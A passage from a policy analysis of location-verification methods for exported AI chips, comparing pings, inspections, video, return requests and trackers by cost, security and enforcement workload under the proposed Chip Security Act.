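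### How CSET compared the methods

Feldgoise told Tavenner that a location check has to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Broadly, an outsider must be able to confirm the result, it must place the chip precisely enough, the owner must not be able to fake it, and the check must work as often as officials need it. The researchers applied these criteria to five categories of method:

- physical inspections;
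- mail-in inspections, where the chip travels to the inspector;
- video inspections;
- inventory management tools;
- geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and ping-based location verification.

Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The other methods failed on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy. The researchers recommend that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria, which currently means inspections or ping-based checks.

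CSET's standard is stricter than the Chip Security Act's. Under the bill's June 2026 text, a company could comply by providing inventories and signed statements, without using either method that CSET considers secure. The Commerce Department could require one of those methods in its own rule, because the bill lets it choose among the mechanisms. A data center with no outside connection cannot answer pings, so under CSET's standard it would have to admit inspectors.

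The researchers compared the two methods that passed by simulating more than 10 million scenarios, modeling what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would likely detect. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any scenario. CSET still concludes that the most effective system would probably add a small number of inspections to the pings, and Feldgoise says pings have serious limitations.

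The 10 million scenarios are combinations of assumptions, not observations of smugglers. The result holds up when the inputs change, but the scenarios cannot test an assumption they all share. For example, if every scenario assumed that owners cannot copy a chip's key, the result might not apply to owners who can. A method can also cost less per detected chip than the alternatives and still miss most of the smuggling.

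### The price of a ping

Avellar and Grunewald, citing Brass and Aarne's 2024 report for IAPS, estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. IAPS estimates that 100 to 500 servers would be needed, which works out to $25,000 per server per year at both ends of the range.

At the top of the range, five years of location checks would cost $63.5 million, which is $1 million plus $12.5 million a year. Spread over a million chips, that is about $64 each, or 0.2 percent of the roughly $31,000 per chip in the Super Micro case.

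Location tracking can add proportionally much more to the cost of a cheap chip than to that of an expensive one. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* reports that Erik Wood of the chipmaker Infineon studied in 2020 what building tracking into a product would require, including final programming in isolated secure rooms. He found that it would turn a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one. Three dollars would add very little to the price of an AI chip, and Nvidia's recent chips already contain the keys needed for tracking.

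At the Super Micro price, $12.5 million would buy about 400 chips, or 0.3 percent of CNAS's median estimate of smuggling for 2024. The checks would cover the direct cost of their servers if they kept that many chips out of China in a year, though a chip's price is a poor measure of its worth to a rival military. Feldgoise thinks the checks could deter some smuggling by making it more expensive, but he calls the amount unknowable.

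The server network costs about the same whether it checks ten thousand chips or a million, whereas every inspection requires another trip. This probably explains much of CSET's result. The advantage would be smaller if BIS were worried about only a few buyers. Suppose there were 50 and each visit cost an illustrative $20,000. Visiting each buyer once would cost $1 million, less than half the price of the cheapest server network, but BIS would know nothing about those chips for the rest of the year. CSET's finding is therefore most relevant to a requirement that covers nearly all exports, as the Chip Security Act's would.

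None of these figures includes much of the labor. Data centers would have to keep their chips reachable, sellers would have to ask why some had stopped responding, and BIS would have to investigate any unexplained cases.

### Inspectors and dummy servers

In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly fooled inspectors with non-working replicas of the servers they had shipped to China. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* adds that they allegedly used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers.

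If an inspector only reads labels, the owner could deceive them by moving labels from one box to another. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check the credentials of the people they meet against a list submitted beforehand, examine the labels for tampering, and confirm that the equipment works, ideally by having a chip attest to its identity.

The inspectors' independence also matters. GZERO Media reports that Nvidia and Super Micro often leave these checks to their local salespeople, who have an incentive to sell more servers, and that prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers. An auditor accredited by BIS would be more independent. But if the data center chose and paid the auditor, as companies do with their accountants, a lenient auditor might win more business.

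Advance notice gives a dishonest owner time to prepare. The Chip Security Act would accept "periodic" on-site audits, and Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the word does not require random or short-notice visits. Rehman is a blogger with no legal background, but the point is sound, and the department could address it by requiring surprise visits in its rule. Avellar and Grunewald's procedure would also alert the company, which would have to send a floor plan, an inventory and the names of its representatives before the inspection. BIS could avoid this by collecting the same papers from every large buyer on a fixed schedule, whether or not it planned a visit.

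### How many chips an inspector has to test

An inspector does not have to test every chip. Suppose 5 percent of the chips on a site's inventory are missing and the inspector picks 60 entries from the list at random. Each pick has a 95 percent chance of landing on a chip that is there, so

chance of finding at least one gap = 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

The result is nearly the same for a site with 10,000 chips as for one with 100,000. Detecting smaller thefts requires a larger sample. If only 1 percent of the chips are missing, an inspector who checks 60 has about a 45 percent chance of finding at least one missing, and would need to check 299 to raise that chance to 95 percent.

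The calculation assumes that the inspector can tell when a chip is missing. If replicas have taken the place of missing chips, an inspector who checks only 60 stickers might not notice, so the 60 sampled chips have to be running and able to prove their identity. The inspector also needs an accurate inventory to sample from.

A site that has diverted no chips will often fail the test too. If 3 percent of its chips are away for repair or in storage, a sample of 60 will include at least one of them 84 percent of the time. The owner then has to produce the chip or the repair records. The sample also gives only a rough estimate of the loss. If three of the 60 chips were missing, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 14 percent, and narrowing that range would require checking more chips.

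Some checks need no sample or inventory. Avellar and Grunewald note that an inspector may see at once that a building could not hold the number of chips its owner is supposed to have. A site's power supply also limits how many chips it can run. According to Tom's Hardware, a landlord in Malaysia ended its contract with Megaspeed in April 2026 and reallocated 68.4 megawatts of capacity. That capacity could run at most 55,000 H100s, assuming about 10 kilowatts for each eight-chip server. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, so an investigator would want to know which other sites had power for the rest.

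### Paper, video and chips sent back

Avellar and Grunewald also consider cheaper alternatives to a visit. They and CSET agree on the value of inspections and pings but differ on random return requests, which closely resemble the mail-in inspections that CSET rejected:

| Method | Effectiveness, per Avellar and Grunewald | Intrusion on the owner, per Avellar and Grunewald | Meets CSET's four criteria |
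|---|---|---|---|
| Document checks | Low | Not invasive | Not among the five categories |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Yes |
| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, during setup only | No |
| Guided video walkthrough | Medium | Relatively invasive | No |
| Random return requests | High | Relatively invasive | No, as mail-in inspections |
| Ping-based checks | High | Not invasive | Yes |

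A document check compares the license and invoice for a sample of chips with the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receipts. Language models could do much of the reading. But the original seller's papers may be accurate even if someone later smuggles the chips, so Avellar and Grunewald think the checks are mainly useful for confirming that American companies are not selling directly to prohibited customers.

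Video saves the inspector a trip but gives the owner more ways to cheat, such as replacing the live video with an AI-generated one. In a guided walkthrough, the auditor tells an employee with a camera where to go, which rack to open and what code to hold up. Fixed cameras can watch continuously, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's do at nuclear sites. Avellar and Grunewald would place each camera within view of another and require it to sign its footage with a built-in key. These measures make footage harder to fake, but footage of a server still does not prove that it contains working chips.

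Under a random return request, the owner would send a chip in for inspection, so an inspector would not have to travel. Avellar and Grunewald develop the idea from research that CNAS (2023) published. BIS would pick a serial number from a central registry and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, where staff would examine it and send it back. An owner who missed the deadline would face an investigation. Unlike a ping, the request also works for chips in storage.

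Data centers already replace faulty chips. A study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing center found that the center replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that return requests would add little to this work. That is true if requests are rare, but testing 60 chips at a site with 10,000 would involve more chips than the 45 or so the site would replace in a normal year at that rate.

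Rare requests would catch companies that divert all their chips much more easily than those that divert a few. If BIS asked for one chip in every 2,000 each year, a shell company that had sent all 2,000 of its chips to China could not answer its one request honestly. A working data center with as many chips that had sold 5 percent of them would have a 95 percent chance of escaping detection that year.

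A smuggler might also fly the requested chip back to Malaysia in time to mail it, since Shenzhen is only about four hours from Kuala Lumpur by air. Avellar and Grunewald would require a well-known shipping company such as DHL, to make it harder to send the chip from the wrong country. This wouldn't stop a smuggler who hands the chip to DHL in Malaysia. Such weaknesses may be why CSET found mail-in inspections insecure. Flying back one chip a year would be much more affordable than flying back 60 at once.

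### Chips that cannot answer

A chip that is in transit, in storage or switched off cannot respond to a ping. How much diversion the checks would catch therefore depends on when smugglers move the chips and how the owner can explain the missed pings.

The Super Micro replicas are an easy case because servers that were supposedly working in a data center would never have responded to a check. The Taiwanese network allegedly kept its first servers in a local data center temporarily before shipping them on. If those servers had been running, they would have passed at first and then stopped responding, so investigators would have known roughly which period to examine. The 50,000 Megaspeed chips that Nvidia said were in warehouses are a harder case because a ping could not distinguish a stored chip from a stolen one.

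A rule could give buyers a fixed period, perhaps 60 days from delivery, to connect their chips or show them to an inspector. This would limit how long buyers could claim that unconnected chips were still in a warehouse. Chips lose value while idle, so few honest buyers would need much longer, except those waiting for a building or a power supply.

US authorities already use a different kind of check on chips in transit. They have secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments that they consider likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Reuters cited two people with direct knowledge of the practice. Outlook Business' *US Embeds Location Trackers in AI Chip Shipments to Curb Illegal Diversions* says the trackers were in shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers and links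 the effort to BIS, the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations.

A tracker that reports from Shenzhen shows that at least the tracker got there, which is evidence a ping cannot provide. But it follows the box or server it is hidden in, so a smuggler who repacks the goods may find it or leave it behind. Its battery may also run out if the smuggler waits to move the servers. Agents have to choose which shipments to track beforehand, so trackers help with buyers the agents already suspect.

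### Ten thousand false leads

Chips that have not been diverted also sometimes stop responding to location checks. If 1 percent of a million such chips stopped responding in a given month, investigators would have 10,000 false leads. If smugglers diverted another 1,000 chips that month and those stopped responding too, only one in 11 unresponsive chips would have been diverted. The Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to add ten employees. Even if they did nothing else, each would have 1,000 false leads to clear a month.

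Grouping the silent chips by owner would help a lot, because at that rate a site with 1,000 chips should have only about ten silent ones. A power cut or a broken cable can silence all 1,000, but such outages usually end within days.

A careful smuggler could remove chips slowly enough to keep missed checks within the normal rate. At a site with 10,000 chips, that would allow 100 a month. Most chips that miss a check for legitimate reasons later respond again, but the smuggled chips would not, so after a year the site would have 1,200 chips that had permanently stopped responding. Investigators would learn more from how long each chip had been unresponsive than from how many were unresponsive that month.

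Chips that respond also help investigators narrow their search. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that BIS has "no idea" which chips to investigate once they have gone overseas. Location checks would identify the chips that are very likely still in place, so investigators could focus on the rest. In the example above, about 99 percent of the chips that had not been diverted would need no further attention. Feldgoise also expects the results to help BIS write more targeted rules.

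Chips whose keys a smuggler had copied would also be among those BIS had stopped looking at. Some of the inspections CSET recommends should therefore go to randomly chosen sites whose chips have passed every ping.

### From a silent chip to an enforcement case

Most chips that don't respond to a location check should never need an investigator. The seller, or an accredited auditor, could first ask the owner for an explanation and a date by which the chip would be back online. If the chip was still offline after that date, the owner could show it in a guided video. BIS would need to step in when a large group of chips stayed offline or the owner's account did not match the sales records. Avellar and Grunewald propose a similar order, with pings as the first check and on-site visits for high-risk exports and unexplained anomalies.

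For the cases that remain, BIS would need the serial numbers each buyer received, people who can test a server, and the host government's permission to visit. It would also need to be willing to act on what it found by refusing licenses, adding the buyer to the Entity List or sending the case to prosecutors. The bill would allow the department to require reports of diversion but would not oblige it to, so BIS might have to write a reporting requirement into its rule before it received many leads.

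The Megaspeed investigation shows how long these steps can take. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, the Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, its agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials and interviewed Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive. Ping records might have shortened the first stage by showing which of Megaspeed's chips were running and where, but they would have done little to shorten the 17 months between the visit and Megaspeed's addition to the Entity List.
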